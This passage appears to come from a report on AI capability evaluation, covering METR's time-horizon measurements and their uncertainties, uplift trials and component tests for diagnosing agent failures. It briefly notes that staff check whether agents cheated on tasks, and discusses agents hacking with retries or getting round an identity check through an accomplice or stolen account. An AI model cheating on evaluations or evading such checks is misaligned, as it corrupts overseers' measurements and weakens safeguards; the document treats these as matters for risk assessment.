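METR's time horizons measure general ability rather than any particular harm. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours.

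A full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to check whether agents cheated. Once the tasks and human completion times exist, this is much less work than building a cyber range.

The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for the period since 2023.

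METR needed harder tasks because models were nearing the limit of what its existing ones could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. From May, METR warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

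The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can mean different increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

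The main limitation is the kind of task tested. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and most have results that a program can check. Real work often depends on context that a newcomer lacks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on work inside the company. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). So an agent's success depends on the kind of work as well as its length.

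Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that METR-style estimates of time horizons at 80% success are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of model ability, not from METR's own tests of the same models, so part of the difference may come from the conversion. But other evidence points the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

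METR's November update also included work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

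Weakness at messy work is less reassuring about hacking than it is about, for example, running a research programme. An agent breaking into a computer can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked, and hacking resembles METR's tasks in that respect. An attacker who can retry may also accept a success rate well below 50%. Under the constant failure rate model that Ord proposed and later dropped, the task length at which an agent succeeds one time in ten is 3.3 times its 50% horizon. For a 27-hour horizon, that is very roughly 90 hours.

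### Trials with people

Human-uplift trials measure how much a model helps the people who use it. They are the most direct way to study harms that need a person's hands or judgement, but they are slow and need many participants. The biology trial, with 153 people, was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate. By the time a trial ends, companies may have released much stronger models.

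A trial that measures speed instead of success can need fewer participants, because people who all succeed can still differ in how long they take. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without one. It also doesn't show what an agent would do alone, because it tested people working with a model.

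### Keeping component tests for diagnosis

None of these alternatives is good at showing why an agent fails. Gorinova and colleagues argue that without component tests, developers have to remove or replace parts largely by intuition, and after each change they must rerun a test that can take hours.

A component test can show what is limiting an agent. Guan and colleagues found that agents averaged below 60% on sliders, drag-and-drop lists and the bars that resize parts of a page, all of which people operate in one or two steps. If a task required five such operations, each with an 80% chance of success, an agent with perfect planning would still complete it only about a third of the time. A developer who knew this would improve the agent's use of these controls before trying a better planner.

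Risk assessors can use the same information to decide what to monitor. If an agent could do everything a harmful task requires except pass an identity check, assessors could repeat that test with every new model, using the best elicitation available. They would also need to keep looking for ways around the check, such as a human accomplice or a stolen account, because these could let the agent complete the task without learning to pass the check.
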